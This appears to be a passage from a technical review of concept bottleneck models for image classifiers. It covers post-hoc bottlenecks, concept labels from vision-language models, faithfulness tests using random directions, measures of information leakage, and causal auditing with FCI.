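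Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, and how much one concept adds depends on which others are in the set. In the example with p and q, knowing only p leaves a 50% chance of guessing the label, so p alone has a completeness of 0, while p and q together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, which average what a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be added to the set. In this example, p and q get 0.5 each.

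Yeh and colleagues also search for new concept vectors that make the set as complete as possible. Because people may not understand a complete set, the search favours vectors that lie close to groups of similar image patches and far from one another. The researchers suggest that if no one can make sense of the best set, the network may depend on properties that are hard to explain.

### Adding a bottleneck to a frozen network

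Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use concept vectors to turn a finished network into a bottleneck. They freeze the backbone and compute a score for each concept i from the activations a:

score_i = (a · v_i) / ‖v_i‖²

This step is the concept projection. The backbone and the projection together act as the concept encoder g. The label predictor f is a linear classifier trained with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero, so that people can interpret the rest.

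The result can be corrected and edited like any other bottleneck, but it is a new model that replaces the last part of the original network and makes its own predictions. Its weights therefore do not explain why the original network reached a particular answer. TCAV has limits, but it is used to analyze the original network itself.

The vectors come from auxiliary labelled data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed only 50 pairs of images per concept, one image with the concept and one without, and could take them from another dataset. For skin lesions, they learned eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from a separate collection of dermatological images. The table compares the accuracy of the original networks with that of the new ones, except for the skin results, which are areas under the ROC curve. This area measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, where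 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| 200 bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| 100 everyday classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that eight concepts are enough to match the original model on both skin datasets. This is fair for the first dataset but overstates the result on the second. On birds, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to do about as well. Performance dropped sharply on everyday classes, probably because the concept list was too coarse to separate them.

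The last column adds a side channel, a linear function of the raw activations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit this channel only after fixing the concept part, so that it supplies information the concepts lack. In their tests, it mostly changed predictions that were wrong. They warn that the side channel could dominate the predictions if the concepts were inadequate.

With a bottleneck of this kind, a user who notices that the classifier relies on an irrelevant concept can also change that concept's weight once, and the change applies to every future image. In a user study, such edits improved accuracy on new kinds of data without retraining.

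### Labels from vision-language models

Collecting even 50 pairs per concept takes a lot of work when there are hundreds of concepts. CLIP, a model that gives an image and a matching description similar vectors, can avoid this work. If CLIP's image encoder is the backbone, the vector for the word "stripes" can serve directly as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 527 concepts for the everyday classes from ConceptNet, a public database of statements such as "a cat has whiskers". Accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.600. They caution that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil.

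*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) extends the idea to other backbones. A language model lists properties that might help to recognise each class, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. CLIP then measures how well each remaining property matches each training image. These similarities serve as surrogate labels to train a projection that reproduces them from the backbone's activations. Finally, the method fits a sparse linear classifier.

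A later method, VLG-CBM, gets yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. VLG-CBM labels a concept such as "yellow crown" as present if at least one box for that phrase has a confidence score above a set threshold. Unlike a similarity score for the whole image, the boxes also show where Grounding DINO found the concept.

### Concepts from the network's own activations

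A list of concepts written in advance may include properties that the backbone cannot detect and leave out ones it relies on. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, start instead from what the trained network already represents. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations a as a longer list of units h, most of which are zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the activations as â. Training minimises

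‖a − â‖² + λ × Σ |h_j|

averaged over the images. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that each image switches on only a few units. Ideally each unit then responds to a single concept.

The units have no names, so De Santis and colleagues use GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, to name them. For each unit, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate the unit and ten that do not. Five of the second ten closely resemble the first ten, which encourages a specific name. GPT-4.1 is not allowed to answer with the name of a class. They merge units with nearly identical names, then have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images and train a new projection on these labels.

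They could have used the autoencoder's units directly as the bottleneck, but they regard a unit's name as only a hypothesis about what it detects. Retraining on labels for the named concept makes the score more likely to track that concept. It also weakens the link to the original network, because the new score follows GPT-4.1's labels rather than the unit the name came from.

The method was more accurate than earlier bottlenecks when their classifiers were equally sparse. In the version that Engineers Ireland reported on, each prediction can use at most five concepts. De Santis told the outlet that ordinary, uninterpretable networks were still more accurate. His group also criticises VLG-CBM because its concept labels for an image depend on the image's class and can therefore reveal it.

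*Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, has language models rate the resulting concepts, and drops those with low ratings, including concepts that describe the background. This may produce a better classifier, but an analyst who wants to know whether a network relies on backgrounds would need to keep the background concepts. The concepts can also vary between training runs. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that training the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random starting point can produce very different concepts.

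### Why random concepts can be accurate

Most papers proposing these methods present high task accuracy as evidence of success. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this evidence by replacing the concept vectors with random directions and training only the final classifier. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks built from real concept lists did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. De Santis and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023, in which random words worked about as well as real concepts.

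A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that all the activations depend on just two underlying numbers, z₁ and z₂, and that the network's output is z₁ + 2z₂. Two random directions might give

r₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and r₂ = z₁ − z₂

Subtracting r₂ from r₁ gives z₁ + 2z₂, which is the network's output. Someone could name r₁ "striped" and r₂ "black wing", and the bottleneck would be perfectly accurate even though its explanation had nothing to do with stripes or wings.

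Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, described by a matrix U, and the random directions form the rows of a matrix P. With at least m random directions, it is almost certain that the activations can be recovered from the scores c = Pa:

a = U (PU)⁺ c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. The classifier can then apply the original network's last layer to the recovered activations. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A few hundred "concepts" may therefore preserve nearly everything in a much larger layer, provided that real activations are as low-dimensional as earlier studies suggest. As a check, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild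 the activations from random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added directions.

A set of concepts can be complete without being interpretable, because its directions can preserve the information in a layer without matching anything a person would name. Limiting each prediction to five concepts makes this harder, since a classifier cannot rebuild a large layer from five numbers.

### Shifted examples and systematic errors

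Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection faithful if no other weights would predict the true concept values better, on average, on the images the model is meant to classify. They identify two reasons why a projection may not be faithful.

One is that auxiliary images can differ from the images in the task. A "striped" vector learned from fabric samples may not recognise stripes on a bird, even though the word means the same in both. A theorem from research on domain adaptation bounds the damage:

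error on the task ≤ error on the auxiliary images + d/2 + other terms

The other terms depend on the amount of data and on how well a single rule could fit both datasets. To estimate the distance d, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If it is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, d is roughly 2(1 − 2ε). If it cannot distinguish the datasets, ε = 0.5 and d = 0. If it errs only 5% of the time, d is 1.8 and the theorem's upper bound on the error is over 90%, which is too high to guarantee much.

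The estimate is more useful for comparing auxiliary datasets, and it needs no concept labels for the task. In experiments with synthetic images, its correlation with the extra error on the new images was above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test comparing bird photographs with Broden, a general collection of labelled images. That test involved only two datasets and required some loose matches between labels, such as "upperparts" with "body".

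The other reason is that surrogate labels can be wrong in a consistent way. Suppose a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it sees water. The projection then learns to detect water, and more training images will not help. For a linear projection trained on surrogate labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the condition under which its weights are also the best ones for the true labels:

average of (surrogate label − true label) × activation = 0, for every concept and every neuron

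The condition holds if the labels are correct, or if their errors are unrelated to the activations.

Random mistakes do much less harm. Suppose someone flips a quarter of the "striped" labels by chance. Striped objects then have the label 75% of the time and plain objects 25% of the time. A projection trained on enough such labels gives scores near 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, and a cutoff of 0.5 still separates the two groups. (Strictly, these errors do not satisfy the condition, since a flip can only lower a striped object's label and only raise a plain one's. They compress the scores but leave the cutoff where it was.)

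### Replacing the learned classifier

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether bottlenecks with good task accuracy can have bad concept scores. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects such as a red striped square on a white background. Shape, colour and texture define its 36 classes, so the correct rule for predicting classes from concepts is known. They trained each bottleneck as usual, then replaced its learned classifier with this oracle rule and left the concept scores unchanged. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the oracle should classify nearly every image correctly.

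The backbone had been trained on images with several objects, while each image in the task contained one. The auxiliary datasets ranged from images like those in the task to abstract patterns. The surrogate labels came from CLIP, Grounding DINO and the newer image model DINOv3.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, learned classifier | Task accuracy, oracle |
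|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

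Every bottleneck looks almost perfect with the learned classifier. The classifier's weights can compensate for wrong scores, because a consistently wrong pattern of scores still identifies a class. The oracle cannot compensate, and its accuracy with Grounding DINO's labels is barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing.

Concept accuracy was 0.85, so it would not have exposed this failure either. Grounding DINO often failed to detect these concepts, and a score that nearly always indicates "absent" is usually right about a concept that most objects lack. The pattern is reversed for images in which all objects share a concept, where concept accuracy is 0.70 and oracle accuracy is 0.99. There, the vectors point almost exactly in the right direction, so the cutoff between "present" and "absent" is probably wrong.

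Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the backbone's activations. Grounding DINO ranked best, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but it did worst with the oracle. The measure is a poor guide on its own because the differences in correlation are tiny and it does not account for the number of errors.

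### From geometric shapes to photographs

Grounding DINO learned from natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the unfamiliar drawings. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic pictures in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They compared surrogate labels with the existing annotations for three datasets: synthetic 3D shapes, photographs of celebrities and photographs of birds. Each cell gives precision, then recall. Precision falls when a model reports absent concepts, and recall falls when it misses present ones.

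| Labelling model | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO labelled shapes poorly and birds very well, so the oracle result of 0.04 should not be taken as typical of photographs. Its labels for faces were mediocre, however, so familiar images are clearly not enough to ensure good labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that the errors of all three labelling models correlated with the backbone's activations on real bird photographs. They did not run the oracle test on birds, so how much those errors would matter there is unknown.

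Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the different labels, using the same expert-written concept list for all. The table shows the bird results. The species score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the concept score is the area under the ROC curve.

| Bottleneck | Labels from | Species score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | people | 0.69 | 0.91 |
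| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Label-free | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The label-free model named birds almost as well as the model trained on human labels, but its concept scores were far worse. VLG-CBM had much better concept scores than the label-free model but was worse at naming birds, so choosing between these two by task accuracy would favor the one with less trustworthy explanations. Chance on the concept measure is normally 0.5, and an average of 0.25 is strangely low, so these figures are safer for comparing models than as absolute levels. When the task was to predict gender from faces, every model had a task score of at least 0.95, but concept scores were 0.75 with human labels and between 0.32 and 0.51 with surrogate labels.

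### Possible remedies

Better labelling models would help, and the ones in these tests were fairly small. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because they are expensive, so few such bottlenecks use them. De Santis and colleagues reduce that cost by sending images to GPT-4.1 in batches of 25, which makes its labels slightly less accurate.

Debole and colleagues also recommend making training less sensitive to bad labels, for example by giving less weight to those the labelling model assigns with low confidence, and asking people to label the concepts with the worst results. *Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by members of the group cited in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), refines these bottlenecks with "minimal annotations". For shifted auxiliary data, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest aligning the activations of the two datasets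 before learning the concept vectors.

A modest number of human labels can also show which concepts need attention. By labelling 100 randomly chosen images for a concept, an analyst can estimate its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The 112 bird concepts would need 11,200 labels, less than 1% of the 1.3 million needed to label every concept in every photograph. Rare concepts need a more targeted sample, because 100 random images may contain only one or two examples, and a score that always indicated "absent" would still look accurate.

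## Does the bottleneck carry only the named concepts?

A concept score can be right about its concept and still contain information about something else. Suppose two species of bird both have black wings. The encoder gives "black wing" a score of 0.9 for every bird of the first species and 0.7 for every bird of the second. With a cutoff of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. Yet a label predictor can tell the species apart perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.8.

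Mutual information puts a number on this. I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Telling two equally common species apart takes 1 bit. The true concept carries 0 bits about the species, because every bird has black wings, but the score carries 1 bit. Leakage is this excess. A score leaks information about the label when

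I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y)

and about another concept j when

I(ĉ_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)

where c_i is the true value of concept i and ĉ_i is its score. The comparison with the true value matters because some overlap is legitimate. Birds with a black crown often have a black throat too, so even a perfect crown score says something about the throat. It leaks only if it says more than the true crown colour does.

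Leakage can cause a model to make a wrong prediction when a user confirms a concept it already had right. In the example, a user looks at a bird of the second species, agrees that its wings are black, and raises the score from 0.7 to 1. The label predictor now receives a score above 0.8 and predicts the wrong species. If the user does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

### Early evidence and the hard bottleneck

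Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two early demonstrations from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of concept encoders and found that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on features of that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that passing graded scores, such as probabilities or logits, to the label predictor lets it use information about other concepts or about the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* (2025) examined whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the image. A score for wing colour should depend on the wing, but learned scores may also depend on other regions.

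Heat maps and locality tests show where an encoder gets its information, while leakage concerns what its output contains. An encoder that predicts crown colour from the throat may give perfect, leak-free scores when the two colours match, but it will fail on birds whose crown and throat differ.

Havasi and colleagues (2022) connected leakage to missing concepts. If the named concepts don't determine the label, a model can lower its training loss by encoding the missing information in the concept scores. Their remedies included a side channel, which gives this information a separate route, and a hard bottleneck, which passes only yes-or-no values to the label predictor. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the label predictor can't use the difference between them.

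Discarding the graded information reduces accuracy, though only slightly in Park's experiments. Switching from probabilities to yes-or-no values lowered it from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds, from 69.6% to 68.8% on ten everyday classes, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a hundred classes.

A hard score can still leak information about the species, but only through its errors. If the encoder marked black wings as "absent" for every bird of the second species, the yes-or-no value would again carry 1 bit about the species. Concept accuracy would then be 50%, so anyone who checked it would notice the problem. Smaller errors are harder to spot, but they still help to identify the species if the few wrong values for each photograph depend on it.

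### Two leakage scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these definitions into two measures, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and the interconcept leakage score (ICL). Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write them as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

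ICL_ij = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) × H(ĉ_j)))

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits before anything is known. The "black wing" score has a CTL of (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. The ICL compares two scores with each other, which differs slightly from the definition above, where a score is compared with the other concept's true value.

Parisini and colleagues report that the two measures strongly predict how models behave when users correct concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. In concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, they found leakage between concepts as well as the leakage to the label that the design permits.

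Moreau and colleagues list three of the causes that Parisini's group identified:

- **Weak concept supervision.** In joint training, a small weight on the concept loss lets the scores drift wherever the label loss pulls them.
- **An incomplete concept set.** The label then depends on information that no true concept value contains.
- **A label predictor of the wrong form.** A linear predictor cannot express a rule such as "exactly one of two concepts is present", but it can still get the answer right if the scores themselves shift to signal it.

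Moreau and colleagues found a related pattern in a model that classifies news articles from their text and pictures. The concepts it predicted worst leaked the most about the label, and concepts that leaked more also shared more information with other concepts. They then added the squared difference between I(ĉ_i; y) and I(c_i; y) to the training loss, which penalises a score for carrying either more or less information about the label than its concept does. Their "true" concept values came from similarity models rather than people, so leakage was measured against those models' estimates.

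CTL and ICL can both miss leakage because they are computed from only one or two concepts at a time. Suppose two concepts are always present, each concept's score is 0.9 or 0.7 at random, and the label is 1 when the two scores match. The two scores together determine the label, but CTL and ICL are both 0 because neither score alone helps predict the label or the other score.

### Why the concept loss does not prevent leakage

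*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the problem to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain all the information about its concept, but nothing prevents the score from containing other information too. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

The concept loss barely penalizes the encoder for using a concept's logit to separate species. Suppose the encoder gives "black wing" a logit of 5 for one species and 10 for another. Both mean "almost certainly present", and the usual concept loss is 0.0067 for the first and 0.00005 for the second.

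The proposed remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, gives every score a target that depends only on the true concept value. For a yes-or-no concept the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which blurs small differences. The extra penalty for a present concept is then

(score − 3)² / 2

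multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. Scores of 5 and 10 now incur penalties of 2 and 24.5, so training pulls both towards 3. Formally, the penalty reduces I(score; x | c), the information that the score contains about the image once the concept is known. At zero, all black-winged birds would have the same distribution of scores, whatever their species.

The target also determines which value a correction should use. Koh and colleagues had to use a percentile of the training scores to represent "present", whereas here the value is 3.

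In practice the penalty will not reach zero, because the encoder would have to predict every concept correctly and with full confidence, even when a wing is blurred. The developer has to weigh the penalty against the label loss, and if the concept set is incomplete, removing the leaked information can make predictions less accurate.

### Robots with unfamiliar feet

On real data, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from its concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of cartoon robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". A known rule, with a little randomness, assigns each robot's type based on eight features, such as head shape, antennae and feet.

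The models were trained on two concept lists. The "oracle" list has seven concepts, including whether the feet are flat or pointy. The "discovered" list is what annotators might produce if they had seen only six of the ten foot shapes and made each one a separate concept. All ten shapes occur in the test, so 40% of the test robots have feet that no concept on this list describes.

The table gives accuracy before and after perfect corrections. An ordinary network reached 88%. The energy-based model learns to measure how well an image, its concepts and its label fit together.

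| Model | Oracle, before | Oracle, after | Discovered, before | Discovered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

Every corrected model beat the ordinary network when given the right concepts, but none did when given the discovered list, even though three of the four designs let information beyond the listed concepts reach the label predictor.

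Skirzyński and colleagues also computed the leakage scores for the discovered list, in a single training run. The CTL was 0.108 for the probabilistic model, 0.098 for concept embeddings, 0.052 for the standard bottleneck and 0.002 for the energy-based model. Until someone corrects a concept, however, the energy-based model predicts the type directly from its encoding of the image. Its concept scores can be free of leakage because the prediction does not depend on them. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's prediction depends on the concepts.

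A model's concept scores can contain leaked information that the model doesn't use. To test whether models use it, Skirzyński and colleagues entered each model's own answers as if they were a user's corrections. If a model gave a concept a probability of 0.7, they entered "present". The model's judgment of whether each concept is present stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the graded score or vector. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots they intervened on. For the automated lists, the standard bottleneck is a label-free one.

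| Model and concept list | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, oracle | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Standard, discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Standard, discovered list labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Standard, written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Concept embeddings, oracle | −16.4 | +18.0 |

The standard bottleneck lost nothing with the discovered list, despite its CTL of 0.052, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values. With automated concepts, even true values made predictions worse, by about as much as the model's own answers did. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage. For label-free bottlenecks, however, the result has another possible explanation. A correction there moves the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, and that jump could disturb the label predictor even if the lost detail was unimportant.

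The same thing happened on real images. On a set of skin lesions, correcting all the concepts raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free bottleneck fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and reached 68.8% after all of them. On 25 bird species, the label-free model fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The noisy attribute labels used as corrections may explain part of that drop, since a bottleneck trained on the same labels reached only 70.6% with every concept corrected. Park likewise found that a label-free model became steadily less accurate on both sets of everyday images as users revealed more concepts.

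A more drastic check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images. Shuffled labels carry no information about the class, so if a jointly trained bottleneck still classifies new images better than chance, its scores must be leaking class information that the labels did not supply. Random directions classified nearly as well as named concepts in Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments for a similar reason.

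Corrections can fail for reasons other than leakage. In the robot images, the encoder could not detect knees. The probabilistic model learns one vector for "present" and one for "absent" by matching its own detector, so the two vectors for knees were nearly identical and a correction changed almost nothing. The source of the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections gave the standard bottleneck 42% of the improvement from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave only 11%. The language model was guessing about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

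### The case for some leakage

If a bottleneck's concepts determine the label, it can predict the label without leakage. This is true of Skirzyński and colleagues' second benchmark, in which a model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. A model can pass boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the boards it judges itself. The standard bottleneck judged 79.8% of clearly legible boards without help, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network.

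Few tasks come with such a rulebook. In his position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts may then be too inaccurate to be useful. He therefore proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the label (sufficiency) and the information about each concept is in the part of the representation that a correction to that concept replaces (localisation).

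The "black wing" score fails the second condition. A single number encodes both the concept and the species, so correcting the concept erases the species information. A model with separate unnamed units can keep the two apart, but that alone does not make its label predictor respond to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga's solution is an extra term in the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y)

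Here g(x | c) is the content of the bottleneck after every concept is set to its true value. The term measures how badly the model predicts the label after a user has corrected every concept. To reduce it, the model has to use the rest of the bottleneck to supply information about the label that the true concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency if corrections are already localised and the label predictor is flexible enough.

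Localisation is thus an assumption of the proof. He hypothesises that it arises in training because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where its true value always appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, inserting the true concept values into 22 of its neurons. Correcting those neurons improved the network's predictions, and the neurons' own outputs came to track the concepts, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

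His main demonstration uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model has those 22 scores and 500 unnamed units. When trained in the usual way, it barely responded to corrections. The table compares the version trained with L_int to an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage.

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 47.6% | 73.3% |
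| Area under the ROC curve for concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Averaged over the series of corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate, partly because of its head start. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's top five were also in the independent model's top five, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0.

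He found similar improvements on four other tasks, with some limits. On a dataset with about 20 images for each of 717 kinds of scene, he randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to stop the models from memorising images. When he kept only 9 of 85 animal concepts, models whose corrections overwrite the leaked information started out more accurate than the independent bottleneck but became less accurate as corrections were made.

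These results show that corrections can be useful even when there is leakage. The concept embedding model in the robot benchmark is another example, since it lost 16 points when given its own answers and gained 18 when given the true ones.

### What the user of a leaky model gives up

If a label predictor receives only yes-or-no concept values, those values fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong, but they cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species. Espinosa Zarlenga maintains that no concept-based model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing, which confuses the prediction with the true label. The hybrid model's accuracy in naming birds is about 26 percentage points higher, but its 22 concepts do not account for that improvement.

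Nor does a good response to corrections show what else influences the prediction. Suppose a knee model computes

severity = 0.5 + 1.2 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing + 0.8 × h

where h is an unnamed unit that detects the scanner of a clinic with many severe cases. If a radiologist corrects the spur score from 0.9 to 0, the prediction falls by 1.08, exactly as it would without h. Every concept score can be accurate and every correction can help, yet the scanner still adds 0.8 to the grade and the radiologist has nothing to correct. Comparing the five largest weights might not reveal the problem either, because hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can add up to a large effect.

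Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general weakness of neural networks. A strict bottleneck offers some protection that an ordinary network lacks, since a shortcut can affect the prediction only by changing a named score, which a user can inspect. When Koh and colleagues reshuffled the backgrounds of bird photographs, their bottlenecks made fewer errors than the standard network. If a bottleneck also has unnamed units, information about the background can reach the prediction through them.

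He also objects that claims about lost interpretability are often unfalsifiable because the people who make them do not define interpretability. Researchers can test the narrower claim that inputs with the same concept values get the same prediction. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score comes close to testing this for models with separate unnamed units. Reporting the score alongside accuracy and the response to corrections would let users see how much of the model the concepts leave unexplained.

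Leaked information is also less dependable when the inputs change. Espinosa Zarlenga cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, as evidence that leakage can severely weaken the effect of corrections on data that differ from the training data. The robots with unfamiliar feet show one way this can happen. In four training runs, the concept embedding model correctly classified 90% to 91% of robots with familiar feet and 71% to 83% of those with unfamiliar feet. Its vectors did contain the missing foot shape, since a simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read the shape from them with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate. The label predictor had also been trained on familiar feet, and it made little use of the information.

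Even so, the leaky model did slightly better than the standard bottleneck on the discovered list, with 87.6% against 85.7% after all corrections. Replacing the six foot shapes with a single better concept, flat or pointy, helped more, raising the standard bottleneck to 92.0%.

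## How can auxiliary variables tell a cause of the prediction from a correlate?

An outside auditor often cannot see inside a model. If a company sells a pneumonia detector and keeps its workings secret, the auditor cannot edit its concept scores, read its activations or retrain it, and can only submit x-rays and record the predictions. Sani and colleagues designed their method for this situation. For each x-ray, the auditor also records auxiliary variables, such as a radiologist's note of fluid around the lung, and then looks for the ones that cause the prediction.

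Hidden confounders are the main obstacle to telling a cause of the prediction from a correlate. Pixels avoid this problem because a model computes its prediction from them alone. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimate the effect of each model input on the output by assuming that there are no hidden confounders, which is reasonable when every input is recorded. Concepts, however, can have hidden confounders. Sani and colleagues assume that the true label causes the concepts, the concepts cause the pixels, and the pixels cause the prediction. Suppose a classifier recognises orioles by their orange colour, but nobody annotated colour. Orioles also have a typical wing shape, so wing shape correlates with the prediction, and adjusting for the other annotated concepts may not remove that correlation.

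### Finding causes by testing for independence

Sani and colleagues use FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm that infers causal relations from patterns of independence and allows for hidden confounders. For example, an invented knee model looks only at bone spurs and gives a high grade to 80% of knees with spurs and 20% of knees without. Half of all knees have spurs, and calcification occurs in 70% of the knees with spurs and 30% of the others. As a result, 62% of calcified knees get a high grade, compared with 38% of the rest, so calcification looks important. But among knees with spurs, 80% get a high grade with or without calcification, and among knees without spurs, 20% do either way. Once the spurs are known, calcification adds no information about the grade, so calcification and the prediction are conditionally independent given spurs.

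FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are independent, or become independent once some set of other variables is known. Here it deletes the edge between calcification and the prediction and keeps the one between spurs and the prediction.

FCI needs more information than this to find the directions of the edges. Sani and colleagues specify in advance that the prediction causes none of the concepts, since a model's output does not alter the image. The remaining edge may then mean that spurs cause the prediction, or that arthritis causes both the spurs and some unannotated change that the model uses. FCI cannot distinguish these explanations with three variables, but it sometimes can with more. Suppose the records also include old injuries and body weight, which are unrelated to each other. Each correlates with spurs, but neither adds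 information about the prediction once the spurs are known. FCI can then rule out a hidden common cause of the spurs and the prediction. If there were one, spurs in a knee with no old injury would be more likely to come from that cause, so the injury record would still help to predict the model's output once the spurs were known.

The result is a partial ancestral graph, in which a concept Z and the prediction ŷ can be related in four ways.

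| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction, directly or through other variables |
| Z ↔ ŷ | Z is not a cause, but a hidden cause affects both |
| Z o→ ŷ | undecided: Z may be a cause, but FCI cannot rule out a hidden common cause |
| no edge | the two are unrelated, or other annotated concepts account for their association |

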